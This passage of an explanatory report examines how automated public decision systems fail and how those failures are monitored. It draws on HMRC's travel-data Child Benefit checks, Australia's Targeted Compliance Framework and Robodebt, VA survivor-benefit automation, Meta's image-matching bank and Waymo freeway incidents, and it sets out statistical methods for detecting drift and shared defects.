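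On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day one tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on another freeway. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that California's motor vehicle department found that the freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them. Waymo then stopped freeway rides across the country, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, but kept operating on surface streets. It said the Route 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions.

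These incidents can support either side. Counting only actual injuries could suggest that construction zones matter less than everyday collisions. But the regulator acted on what could have happened, and a car that enters a work zone at speed could kill several people. No such crash has happened so far, but that is weak evidence that the risk is low when the cars have driven few freeway miles. The rule of three also assumes independent cases, and seven cars that make the same mistake on the same day are not independent.

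### When staff can take the rare cases

Many rare cases do little harm if someone recognises them in time. Suppose the agency can identify 90% of its unusual files before deciding them, and staff get 2% of those wrong. Staff would make 360 errors on 18,000 files, the system would make 400 on the 2,000 that were missed, and the 980 errors on ordinary files would remain. The total would fall from 4,980 to 1,740. If the agency identified only half of the unusual files, the total would be 3,180, or 2,980 if staff made no errors. In this example, finding the unusual files matters more than having perfect staff.

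False alarms are tolerable as long as staff can handle them. If the agency sent staff 1% of the ordinary files by mistake, they would have 9,800 files to read in addition to the 18,000 unusual ones.

Referral works best when a simple rule can pick out the unusual feature from data already in the system, such as a foreign address, an empty field or a certificate in another language. The Medicaid households were easy to find this way. CMS let states continue if staff reviewed every household with more than one member that had not returned its form, and manually renewed anyone who still qualified. Staff did not need to know in advance which households the fault had affected, because this broad and obvious category included them.

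Referral fails when nothing in the file looks odd. Nobody can flag a divorce that was never recorded, or a household that picked the closest of six types on a form because none fit exactly. Families in Northern Ireland whose child benefit stopped because of incomplete travel records had a similar problem. *Beyond Metadata* (2026), a study of medical imaging, makes the same point that hidden groups of patients don't always match the information developers have about them.

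Software that looks for unusual inputs helps only partly. It finds stark outliers but struggles with subtle differences in how hospitals take X-rays, according to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026). Customer-service tests by Rabanser and colleagues suggest that asking the AI system how confident it is may not help.

Waymo's cars show both the value of referral and its limits. A car can contact a person for help in an uncommon situation, and Waymo says this helped it expand safely. But a car that doesn't recognise a construction zone has nothing to trigger a request for help. After the spring incidents, Waymo made changes that included identifying planned construction zones better in advance and slowing a car when it detects that it might be in one. Slowing down helps in cases that are hard to recognise because the car doesn't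 have to be certain. The November incidents suggest that these measures were not enough.

An agency that can't reliably identify the rare cases can also choose a safer default. CMS allowed states to extend coverage for potentially affected people by up to 12 months while the states repaired their systems. Some people who no longer qualified would presumably have stayed insured at public expense, but the states would not have had to work out which children were about to lose coverage by mistake.

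## Does a tested system stay reliable when rules, data and procedures change?

An audit of 3,000 renewals may no longer describe a system if the cases it handles have since changed (distribution shift), even if nobody has altered the software. Routine work mostly stays much the same from year to year, as people expect, but changes that seemed minor to the people in charge led the UK's tax authority and an Australian welfare system to wrongly stop payments. The tax authority had just completed a successful pilot, and the welfare system had been running for about four years.

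### Cases, answers and procedures

The mix of cases can change, which statisticians call covariate shift. Suppose the share of unusual files at the agency in the running example grows from 2% to 4% because more recipients move abroad. The system then makes 960 errors a year on ordinary files and 8,000 on unusual ones. The total rises from 4,980 to 8,960, even though the system handles each kind of file as well as before.

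The right answer for the same case can also change, which researchers usually call concept drift. If the legislature raises the age limit for a child's payment from 16 to 17, the files of 16-year-olds look just as they did last year, but every refusal is now wrong. In symbols, let x be the contents of a file and y the right decision. Then

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x),

where P(x) is how common each kind of file is and P(y | x) is how likely each decision is to be right for that kind. Covariate shift changes P(x), and concept drift changes P(y | x).

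An organisation can also change the procedure around the system, such as which cases staff remove beforehand or what happens to people while a case is open. Suppose software flags 1,000 files as doubtful and half of the flags are wrong. If a clerk phones each recipient first, the mistakes lead to 500 unnecessary calls. If the agency stops the payments before checking, the software's error rate is the same, but 500 households go without money.

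### Travel records and child benefit in the UK

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK's tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families and describes it as "fairly simple". Most families don't have to confirm that they still qualify until the child turns 16, so HMRC may keep paying for years after a family has moved abroad. To find these families, HMRC arranged for the Home Office, the interior ministry, to compare the list of claimants with airline passenger records. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) gives the history of this work, as investigated by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog.

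The Home Office warned HMRC that travel records alone could not establish where someone lived. The records showed passengers' travel plans, so a person who cancelled a holiday at the last minute could appear to have left the country. They also covered only flights, so someone who flew out and came home by ferry could appear never to have returned.

In the pilot, between March and December 2024, the Home Office checked a random sample of 200,000 claimants and found 4,262 who seemed to have been out of the UK for 12 weeks or more. Experienced HMRC staff then looked for signs that these people were still working in the UK in the records of Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which employers deduct income tax, and ruled out 12% of them. HMRC suspended payments to the 3,656 claimants who remained after this and a few other checks, and asked them to prove they lived in the UK. It concluded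 that 61% of them were ineligible, compared with 50% in its other Child Benefit investigations, and took this as support for suspending payments immediately.

HMRC started the full rollout in August 2025 with a different procedure. It moved the PAYE check to the end of the process because the experienced staff it had planned to use were not available, but it still suspended payments first. It also sent an untested 14-page form with more than 70 questions to everyone who had travelled to the European Economic Area. The Home Office's matches now covered possible absences over the past five years instead of the past 12 months. HMRC had not planned this last change and noticed it only after the rollout had begun, because the share of claimants who matched was about the same as before.

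| | Pilot (2024) | First rollout (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Confirmed eligible | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Removed because of PAYE records | 527 (13%), before suspension | 5,327 (22%), after suspension |
| Undecided in April 2026 | 0 | 628 (3%) |

In the rollout, 59% of the people whose payments HMRC suspended turned out to be eligible or had PAYE records that cleared them. The pilot had also suspended payments to 1,411 eligible people, but the rollout did this to about ten times as many in three months.

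### Why the results got worse

HMRC thinks the share of ineligible claimants fell because, once problems emerged, it let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without sending documents. The National Audit Office thinks this probably lowered the standard of evidence. HMRC also said the PAYE check it brought back in late October was less thorough than the original and favoured claimants. Some of the 14,156 people in the 59% may therefore not have qualified. The figures could be wrong in the other direction too, because HMRC ended payments to people who didn't reply, and some of them may have been eligible.

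The missing PAYE check explains only part of the difference. Among claimants whom PAYE records did not clear, 61% were ineligible in the pilot, compared with about 49% in the rollout. The telephone confirmations, the longer look-back or both may explain this gap. An absence four years ago is weak evidence of where someone lives now, and the longer look-back also brought in parents who had been abroad before their child was born. HMRC changed several things within a few months, so it is hard to say how much each change mattered.

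The travel data had a separate gap for Northern Ireland, because people there often fly out of Belfast and come home through Dublin and across the land border, where nobody records their return. HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026), wrote to Parliament's Treasury Committee that 744 (90%) of the 826 Northern Ireland claimants HMRC investigated were eligible. The gap was there from the start, and HMRC mentioned it in its documents. If Northern Ireland had the same share of cases in the pilot as in the rollout, the pilot included nearly 130 Northern Ireland cases, too few to make a 61% success rate look suspicious.

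HMRC told the National Audit Office that it had not used automated decision-making, because staff followed guidance and suspended each payment themselves. But staff suspended payments before anyone had established where the claimant lived, so for the claimant the process was hardly different from an unsupervised system.

HMRC recognised around mid-October that something was wrong, as calls from claimants increased and newspapers and members of Parliament took up their cases. It stopped opening enquiries at the end of the month. It also apologised and restored many payments automatically. By the end of December it had closed 93% of the cases in which it found the claimant eligible. HMRC could not say how long people had waited on average to get their payments back. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people.

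### The relaunch and the later figures

HMRC still found thousands of people in the first rollout who should not have been receiving the money. It estimates that the rollout saved £60 million, less than half the £128 million it had expected in the first year. Based on the pilot, it had forecast savings of £366 million over five years. In June 2026 it expected the long-term savings to stay broadly the same, but by September Marks expected them to be lower than forecast.

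HMRC resumed enquiries in March 2026 with a limit of 50 new ones a week, and raised the limit to 100 in the second half of April. It restored the PAYE check at the start, added ferry and Channel Tunnel records, and excluded Northern Ireland claimants who had travelled to Ireland. Claimants now have a month to reply before HMRC suspends anything. This reply period probably protects people most, because it limits the harm from faults that HMRC hasn't discovered yet.

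By 27 July, HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650. Marks reported that almost half of the closed enquiries had found the claimant ineligible, compared with 39% in the first rollout. This is weaker evidence of improvement than it seems, because HMRC now removes people with UK jobs before it counts anyone, while the 39% includes them. Without the 5,327 people whom PAYE records cleared, the first rollout's rate would also be about half.

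The 650 closed cases may also be unrepresentative. In the first rollout, 19% of the cases that HMRC had closed by October were ineligible. This share fell to 8% in November and December, rose to 41% in February and settled at 39%. It rose, although the claimants were the same, because HMRC had closed the eligible cases first. People who qualified had a reason to reply quickly.

HMRC is considering a longer look-back again, this time deliberately and with a safeguard for absences that ended before the family claimed the benefit. Neither the pilot nor the first rollout tested that combination, so HMRC will need new evidence.

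### "Must" becomes "may" in Australia

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework sets penalties for job seekers on income support who miss compulsory tasks, such as appointments or job applications. People who miss them repeatedly enter a "penalty zone". After a third failure there, they lose their payment for at least four weeks and must apply again. An official at Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, first decides whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If the official records no reasonable excuse, the computer cancels the payment automatically.

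Until April 2022 the software's cancellations matched the law, which required officials to reduce or cancel the payment in these cases. Parliament then replaced "must" with "may", and officials also had to consider whether a penalty was appropriate, for instance when someone had missed a morning appointment but turned up later that day. The software went on cancelling payments until July 2024, when the head of the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, which is responsible for the policy, paused these cancellations. They had affected 964 people. Some reports give the number as 9,642 because someone read the footnote mark after 964 as a digit.

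The department had drafted the amendment itself. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), its policy team believed the new wording only reflected existing practice and assumed the lawyers knew how the automated process worked, while the lawyers assumed the policy team understood what the new wording meant. Services Australia asked about the removal of "must" in April 2021 and said a meeting was "critically important". The department replied that it did not intend to change any processes, and the ombudsman found no record of further objections.

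### Why the quality checks passed

Both organisations had quality checks. Before each release, the department tested whether its software followed the business rules, the instructions that programmers work from. Nobody had updated those rules after the amendment, so software that broke the new law could still pass. The department also reviewed individual cases, but mainly to check whether the decisions were sound, not whether the computer system complied with the legislation.

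Services Australia's checking system covered whether legislation supported a decision. The Commonwealth Ombudsman thought the system was unlikely to have caught the error, because the agency assumed that automatic cancellation was lawful. Even a careful checker will approve a decision if they share the mistaken belief behind it.

Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising the department on something else. The department received draft advice confirming it in March 2024 but took until July to pause the cancellations. Another 45 people then lost payments automatically under a related provision, which the department did not pause until September.

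In June 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte completed a review of the whole computer system. Deloitte could not give assurance that the system's decisions were sound, and it found that repeated software changes had unanticipated consequences, some of which harmed job seekers. This suggests that the amendment was not the only change the department had failed to follow through.

The Australian case involved fixed rules, but a trained system could fail in the same way. If a developer trained a model on cancellation decisions from before April 2022, every case without a reasonable excuse in the training data would end in a penalty. The model would learn the old law and be highly accurate when tested on held-back cases from the same years.

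### Compensation for the cancelled payments

All these cancellations were unlawful because nobody had considered whether to cancel, but an official who had might still have cancelled some of the payments. The department decided to compensate only people who would have kept their payment if an official had exercised the discretion properly. By 1 December 2025, it had recommended compensation for 651 of the 964, and 604 had received a total of A$872,963.80, about A$1,450 each. The error rate was therefore 100% if we count unlawful decisions, but roughly two-thirds if we count only wrong outcomes. These figures come from the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025).

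That second report, in December 2025, concluded that the department's approach to compensation was neither fair nor reasonable. In its first letters, the department did not tell people when it had cancelled their payment or why. Anyone who had also borrowed money or paid late fees had to make a separate claim, sometimes about events more than three years earlier. First Nations people made up 46% of those who lost payments unlawfully, but an average of 16% of people in the employment programme.

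The government has since funded a wider scheme for other cancellations under the same framework. It covers penalties for refusing or leaving work, and payments the system cancelled too early, generally because of an IT fault and in some cases as far back as December 2020. Under the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Principles of compensation*, people can claim additional losses from the start, which addresses one of the ombudsman's criticisms. The department began sending invitations in October 2026.

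On 26 October the department also restarted two parts of the framework, despite objections from welfare groups. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, Simon Duggan (2026), who heads the department, expects the cancellations affected by the 2022 amendment to resume in the first quarter of 2027, with people involved in key parts of the decision. The 2022 law also required the department to adopt safeguards for digital services. The department delayed this, partly to stay consistent with the government's response to Robodebt, an earlier automated scheme that harmed welfare recipients. In late October 2026 it was still considering comments on a draft.

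### Comparing new cases with old ones

The cheapest way to monitor a system is to compare the cases arriving now with those from the test period, because nobody has to work out the right answers. One common measure, which banks use for credit scores, is the population stability index. The analyst sorts cases into groups and calculates

PSI = Σ (bᵢ − aᵢ) × ln(bᵢ / aᵢ),

where aᵢ is the share of group i in the test period and bᵢ is its share now. If nothing has changed, the index is 0. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 a large one.

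This rule of thumb can miss changes that matter. When the agency's unusual files double from 2% to 4%, the index is

0.02 × ln(4/2) − 0.02 × ln(96/98) ≈ 0.014.

The index is far below 0.1, although the number of errors has risen by 80%. It gives little weight to small groups, where this agency's errors are concentrated. The agency would do better to track the share of unusual files directly, at least for the kinds it can recognise.

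The choice of what to compare matters too. HMRC looked at the share of claimants who matched travel records, which stayed steady. A chart of the dates of their absences would almost certainly have shown in the first week that the look-back was longer than the 12 months used in the pilot. Comparing inputs would not have exposed the Northern Ireland problem, because the pilot had it too.

No comparison of inputs could have detected the Australian amendment. The job seekers, their missed appointments and their excuses could have been the same in May 2022 as in March. Only P(y | x) had changed, and estimating it requires knowing the correct answers.

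### Auditing finished cases

Auditing a sample of decisions supplies those answers. In the Australian case, a single file would have been enough for an auditor who applied the amended law, because the fault affected every cancellation of this type. But an auditor who applied the department's business rules could have read all 985 decisions (a few people lost their payment more than once) without finding the fault.

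HMRC could have learned more from an audit than from comparing inputs, but the audit results arrived slowly and in a misleading order. An auditor can get around this by drawing a random sample of cases on the day they open and following each one to the end, instead of counting only the cases that have closed so far. HMRC could have done this with the enquiries it opened in August by checking PAYE records and phoning claimants. It opened only about 2,000 enquiries before it scaled up in mid-September, and nearly 22,000 afterwards.

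The auditor would also have had to split the results by region, because an overall figure would have hidden the Northern Ireland problem.

### Checking every week without false alarms

Managers want to check a system's results often, but frequent testing makes false alarms likely. Suppose an analyst tests each week's new cases for a rise in errors, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time. Over a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^52, or 93%, and staff will soon ignore the test.

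A sequential test allows any number of looks. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the best-known version during the Second World War, to inspect military supplies. The analyst chooses an acceptable error rate p₀ and a worrying one p₁, and starts with a score of 1. Each wrong decision in the audit multiplies the score by p₁/p₀, and each right one multiplies it by (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀). If the true rate is still p₀, the score stays the same on average, because

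p₀ × (p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₀) × (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀) = 1.

If a score starts at 1 and has no tendency to grow, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, even if the analyst checks it after every case indefinitely. The analyst can therefore raise the alarm at 20 and keep the risk of a false alarm to at most 5%.

In HMRC's case, an error is a suspended payment to someone who was eligible. The error rate was 39% in the pilot and about 60% in the rollout, so p₀ = 0.4 and p₁ = 0.6 are convenient choices. Each eligible claimant multiplies the score by 1.5, and each ineligible one divides it by 1.5. Since 1.5^8 is about 26, the alarm goes off when the audit has found eight more eligible claimants than ineligible ones. At a true error rate of 60%, this takes 40 audited cases on average. If the later telephone confirmations inflated the 60%, the real change was smaller and the alarm would have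 taken longer. Even so, an audit of a few hundred of the August cases might have warned HMRC before it suspended most of the payments.

Sequential tests are much slower when errors are rare. To detect a rise in the error rate from 0.5% to 0.9%, the agency would have to audit about 2,300 files on average. At 100 audits a week, this would take about 23 weeks, during which the system would make about 1,750 more errors than it would have at the old rate.

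Researchers are also trying to make such tests identify the kind of change. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that adjusts to mild changes in the inputs, raises an alarm at harmful ones and helps to tell whether the relation between inputs and right answers has changed. It performed better than earlier methods on real datasets. That distinction would help an agency, because a new mix of cases and a new law need different repairs. But a method like this relies on labelled cases for the right answers, and in Australia the people labelling them would have used the old rule.

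| Change or fault | Comparing inputs | Auditing a random sample |
|---|---|---|
| HMRC's longer look-back | Would show it at once, if someone compares the dates of absence | Would show more eligible claimants, but not why |
| HMRC's missing PAYE check | Would show it only if someone looks up employment for the suspended claimants | Would show it within weeks, if staff pursue the sampled cases |
| Return journeys to Northern Ireland through Ireland | Would miss it, because the pilot had the same gap | Would show it if the results are split by region |
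| Australia's change from "must" to "may" | Would miss it | Would show it in the first case, but only if auditors apply the new law |

### Retesting after a change

The remaining safeguard is to test again whenever something relevant changes. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's guide to automated decisions recommends basing tests on the legislation, repeating them each time someone modifies the system and continuing to test throughout its life. Retesting after each modification would not have been enough in Australia, because nobody had modified the system. It would not have been enough for HMRC either if "the system" meant only the software that matched the records.

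HMRC also did not have to tell anyone outside about its new procedure. The government board that had approved the use of travel data based on the pilot was responsible only for the data sharing, not for what HMRC did with the matches. The board has since introduced an annual check in which departments declare such changes. HMRC opened all 23,794 enquiries in about three months, so an annual check could easily have come too late.

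Organisations can link each test case to the legal provisions behind it, so that someone has to reconsider the expected results when those provisions are amended. In the Australian system, one test case might have covered a job seeker in the penalty zone who misses a morning appointment without a reasonable excuse and comes in that afternoon. From April 2022, the expected result would have been for an official to decide whether to cancel the payment, and the software would have failed the test the first time anyone ran it.

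## What high volume does to a small error rate

If testing misses a fault, the number of people affected depends on how many cases the system decides before someone stops it. The agency in the running example gets about 0.5% of its decisions wrong. That rate would mean one error every two years in an office with 100 cases a year, but with the agency's million renewals a year it means about 5,000 errors, or nearly 14 a day.

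Clerks with the same error rate would also make 5,000 errors, so the total alone is not an argument against automation. It matters more whether the errors are independent or have a common cause.

### Scattered errors and shared defects

Suppose each renewal has its own 0.5% chance of going wrong, whatever happens to the others. The yearly total then varies around 5,000 with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of

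√(1,000,000 × 0.005 × 0.995) ≈ 71.

High volume makes the number of independent errors very predictable. In nearly every year the total would be between 4,800 and 5,200, so the agency could plan for that many appeals and corrections.

Now suppose the system normally makes no errors, but each year there is a 0.5% chance that one shared defect spoils every case. The average is still 5,000 a year, but the standard deviation is

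1,000,000 × √(0.005 × 0.995) ≈ 70,500.

Human offices can have shared errors too, but usually on a smaller scale. If 50 clerks decide 20,000 files each, a clerk who misunderstands a rule can get at most 20,000 wrong. The table compares the three situations.

| How errors arise | Average per year | Standard deviation | Chance of a year with no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each case has its own 0.5% chance of an error | 5,000 | about 71 | practically zero |
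| Each of 50 clerks has a 0.5% chance of getting all their files wrong | 5,000 | about 10,000 | 78% |
| One system has a 0.5% chance of getting every file wrong | 5,000 | about 70,500 | 99.5% |

A good record is weak evidence about the third situation, because the agency would have about a 95% chance of going ten years without an error (0.995^10), and every audit in those years would find nothing.

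Real systems probably make both kinds of error. If n is the number of cases, p the error rate and ρ the correlation between the errors in any two cases, the standard deviation is

√(n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)).

Setting ρ = 0 gives the first row of the table, and setting ρ = 1 gives the last. Even a correlation of 0.001 raises the standard deviation from 71 to about 2,230. A correlation that small would be hard to notice in a small test, because in a sample of 100 cases it would raise the standard deviation by only about 5%.

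A defect rarely lasts exactly a year. The number of cases it spoils is the number decided per day, times the share it affects, times the days until someone stops it. A defect that touches every renewal for 14 days reaches about 38,400 people, nearly as many as the 40,000 reached by one that touches only 1% of renewals but lasts four years. This differs from errors accumulating within one long job, because each case here may take only a single step.

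### Death benefits for veterans' families

The VA system that wrongly approved $22,692 for a veteran's family has made errors of both kinds. It processes claims for a monthly benefit for relatives of veterans who died because of their military service. If a claim meets every rule, the system produces the decision, authorises the payment and writes the letter. It granted about 8,100 claims this way between September 2023 and August 2024.

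The VA Office of Inspector General checked two random samples of 80 granted claims each. One covered deaths that high blood pressure had caused or contributed to, because early tests had suggested a higher risk of errors in such claims. The other covered all other causes of death. All 160 decisions failed the requirement to list the evidence. Most mentioned only the death certificate and often left out documents such as those proving that the claimant was the surviving spouse. In 145 cases, the letter also lacked the required findings in the claimant's favour. Its "Findings of Facts" section typically referred the reader to a general attachment about the law.

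Clerks who sometimes forgot to list a document would have got at least a few of the 160 cases right. A failure in every case almost certainly comes from the system's design.

The payment errors were rarer and more varied. In the nine that the reviewers found, the software had accepted a cause of death unrelated to military service, failed to verify a claimant's eligibility, used the wrong start date or left out a caregiver allowance. The widely quoted figures of at least 2% of grants and at least $2.7 million are cautious lower limits. The best estimate was 418 grants, about 5%, and $6.7 million. But nine cases are too few for a precise estimate, so the 90% confidence interval is wide, from $1.6 million to $11.8 million. These amounts include both underpayments and overpayments.

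A VA analyst reported the missing evidence in April 2020. Staff closed the report the same month because they thought mentioning the application in the letter and the death certificate in the decision satisfied the law. The VA Office of Inspector General reviewed 20 more decisions from September and October 2025 and found similar errors.

VA's quality reviews were unlikely to find the problem. For automated claims, reviewers mainly checked whether the software had misread data, departed from its rules or reached the wrong result. For claims handled by staff, the checklist also covered the summary of evidence and other legal requirements. VA defended the difference by saying that the manual checklist is meant to catch "human variance", which doesn't exist in a system that follows fixed rules. That is a good reason to check fewer automated cases, but it doesn't justify checking fewer requirements.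 If the software leaves the same thing out of every letter, a reviewer with a complete checklist can find the omission by reading one.

Several points count in VA's favor. The evidence supported most of the grants, and the software could not refuse anyone. Some deficiencies were minor, such as about 6,500 internal summary sheets with information in the wrong order. Staff also broke one of the same rules by often writing a short explanation of a decision when VA's manual required a long one. VA has since dropped that requirement for all survivors' claims. The review did not sample claims decided by staff, so it can't show whether staff make fewer payment errors than the software.

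VA also disputed parts of the report, saying that its automated decisions comply with all legal requirements and that the law sets no minimum number of favourable findings. It objected that the report did not explain why claims involving high blood pressure were more prone to error. The VA Office of Inspector General replied that it had never concluded they were, and had sampled more of them only to test an early suspicion. VA still agreed to revise the checklist. It also planned to improve the letters after moving to a new platform, with a target date of 31 October 2026.

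VA is exploring generative AI for further steps in disability claims, including sorting documents and making preliminary decisions. Sterling Thomas, chief scientist at the US Government Accountability Office, warned Congress that errors in such systems may be harder to detect because even the designers may not fully understand how the systems produce their output (Thomas (2026), in *VA Disability Benefits*). In the present system, by contrast, someone can read the rule that leaves out the evidence.

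### Robodebt

In Australia, a shared defect created debts, whereas VA's most common defect affected what letters said. From 2015 to 2019, the government ran a scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover welfare overpayments. Benefits depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, which recipients reported themselves, but employers gave the tax office a total for a longer period, often the whole tax year. The government compared the two sets of figures and asked people to explain any difference. If they didn't reply or couldn't explain it, the scheme divided the employer's total evenly among the fortnights and calculated a debt as if the result were the person's real earnings.

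This method, called income averaging, works only for people who earn the same amount every fortnight. It is particularly unsuitable for students because the academic and tax years don't coincide, according to The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*.

The Australian Government Solicitor's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019), filed in a court case against the scheme, sets out one calculation in detail. Deanna Amato earned $24,811 from a café in the tax year that ended in June 2012. (All amounts in this case are in Australian dollars.) She began full-time study in February and received a student allowance from April. The department calculated her fortnightly income as

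$24,811 / 366 days × 14 days ≈ $949.05

and substituted this for the amounts she had reported. It concluded that she owed $2,924.28, which was $42 more than the allowance she had received for those weeks, because it had also started the calculation a fortnight too early. A penalty brought the total to $3,215.38.

The department sent its letters to an address that Amato had left in 2014. In September 2018 it took her entire tax refund of $1,709.87, and she learned about the debt from her accountant the following January. When she called, an officer corrected the start date and reduced the debt to $2,504.42, but kept the averaging. Only after she sued did the department ask her employer and her bank for records. They showed that the department had overpaid her by $1.48 in one fortnight and underpaid her by $3.81 in the next.

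Checking whether the method produced credits as well as debts could have raised doubts much earlier. In Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*, the statistician Noel Cressie notes that it should have produced both, because an average that is too high for some fortnights is too low for others. Cressie thinks people checking real cases would have stopped the scheme almost immediately.

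Before Robodebt, staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those most likely to involve an overpayment and asking employers for exact figures where necessary. The new scheme was meant to cover 866,857 discrepancies from three tax years. According to the royal commission that later investigated it, the earlier reviews had probably found most of the money. The higher volume therefore meant weaker cases and less checking of each one, so the government could not expect the old success rate to continue. The commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), adds that only about 40% of people made contact during the 2015 pilots. Officials could have expected income averaging to determine the result for most of the rest.

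The Federal Court judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026) gives the final scale. The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. For some, a proper recalculation produced a debt at least as large as the amount the government had taken. But in every case, the government had no proper legal basis for claiming a debt from averages alone.

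The royal commission found that the scheme produced inaccurate results and broke the income rules in the Social Security Act, according to a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA (*Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report*, 2024). In 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers had raised concerns about averaging. The commission thought it was apparent by early 2017 that the scheme was unfair and probably illegal, yet it continued until November 2019. Tribunals repeatedly rejected averaging in individual cases, but the government kept using it for everyone else. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) therefore recommended a system for alerting senior officials to important tribunal rulings.

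Robodebt is limited evidence about AI because people chose and defended the averaging policy, and the process was only partly automated. A compliance officer typed Amato's earnings into the calculator. It is better evidence of what happens when automation makes a bad rule easy to apply, as also happened with Michigan's unemployment fraud system.

A court approved a first settlement of about A$112 million in 2021. The parties agreed on a second in 2025, after the royal commission uncovered new documents, and Beach approved it on 23 June 2026. The government will pay up to A$548.5 million more, including A$475 million in compensation. About 125,000 people have registered, and the scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion in all, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). The budget package that included Robodebt was supposed to save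 A$1.7 billion over five years.

### One wrong picture in Meta's database

A single wrong entry in an image database can have the same effect as a bad rule. In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon that imitated the national police crest and showed three officers beating someone on the ground. Sixteen months later, Meta's software removed it because it matched a picture in a Media Matching Service bank, a database of images that reviewers have judged to break the rules. Meta stores each image as a short string of data and can automatically remove every copy it finds.

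A reviewer had mistakenly added the cartoon to a bank of images related to criminal organisations, even though Meta normally requires two reviewers to agree before an image enters this kind of bank. The software then removed copies of the cartoon, as it was designed to do. A test of how accurately it matched images would have counted every removal as a success.

The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) reports that users appealed 215 removals of the cartoon and won 210 of those appeals, or 98%. The successful appeals restored individual posts, but the picture stayed in the bank, so the software could keep removing other copies. Meta's alert for this situation went off around the time the post in this case was removed, but the picture was still in the bank a month later. Meta took it out only after the board chose the case, and then reversed all the remaining removals and their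 penalties.

The 98% covers only people who appealed, so it is not the error rate for all copies of the cartoon or for the whole bank. Meta did not let the board publish the total number of removals. The harm to each user may have been small (only three people had viewed this post), but together the removals suppressed criticism of the police at a time when it mattered.

Meta could have acted after far fewer appeals. Suppose users win 5% of appeals when an image belongs in the bank. If the appeals are independent, the chance that the first five all succeed is 0.05^5, or about 3 in 10 million. Five successful appeals in a row would have been enough reason to suspend the entry while someone reviewed it again.

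Meta has since described a similar feature. In *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, last updated in June 2023, the company said it expected more teams to adopt an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses enforcement against an image after a small number of successful appeals. For some established banks, staff already picked out images with many appeals within 48 hours for possible review. Meta declined to publish error rates for its banks, arguing that they would be misleading without context because a later step may correct an earlier error. That can be true, but in this case the later steps corrected only the posts of people who appealed.

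### Fixing a shared defect once

Supporters of automation can reply that an organisation can fix a shared defect once for everyone. If 50 clerks sometimes forget to list evidence, their manager has to retrain all 50, and some will still forget. With automated letters, VA can instead change the software that writes them.

Past cases can also be easier to correct when the errors share a cause. To find 5,000 scattered errors in a million renewals, the agency would have to check every file again. If a defect spoiled every renewal for 14 days, the agency could list all 38,400 by date and use the corrected software to redo them. Meta could reverse every removal of the cartoon because they all came from the same entry. In 2020 the Australian government reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. A shared defect that someone finds quickly may therefore do less lasting harm than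 a smaller number of scattered errors that nobody finds.

But in all three cases someone had noticed the problem long before the organisation fixed it. VA had its analyst's report, Meta had an alert and the Australian government had legal advice. More monitoring would have helped less than a person with authority to stop the system and a deadline for deciding whether to stop it. Outsiders can also help if they can see the rules. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that departments make the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available to independent experts.

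To correct old cases, an organisation also needs records of which version of a rule decided each case and what information the software used. VA's decisions often didn't list that information. For Robodebt, much of it had never been in the files, because the department had stopped asking employers for fortnightly pay, so the department could not just run a corrected program on the old data. Cancelling all the debts avoided this problem but also forgave some that people really owed.

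Even with perfect records, correcting the rule doesn't undo the harm already done to each person. Robodebt victims can take a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750, or ask for an individual assessment of losses such as psychiatric illness. The settlement also covers people who became mentally ill after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt contributed to that death. Beach expects the last of the individually assessed claims to be paid by the end of July 2028, almost nine years after the scheme ended. He allowed up to A$60 million for administering the settlement.

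A fix also applies to every case, so it can introduce a new error into all of them. The agency can limit this risk by first trying each change on a small share of cases. If it applied a new rule to a random 1% of renewals for two weeks, a fault that spoiled every one of them would affect about 384 people instead of 38,400. This works only if someone checks those renewals before the agency extends the rule to the rest.

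## Do human reviewers and appeals catch the errors?

A reviewer prevents harm only by noticing errors and correcting them. The earlier calculation for the agency's ordinary files assumed that the reviewer corrects half of the errors. Experiments, official reviews and appeal records give some idea of how realistic that assumption is.

### Trusting the system and missing rare errors

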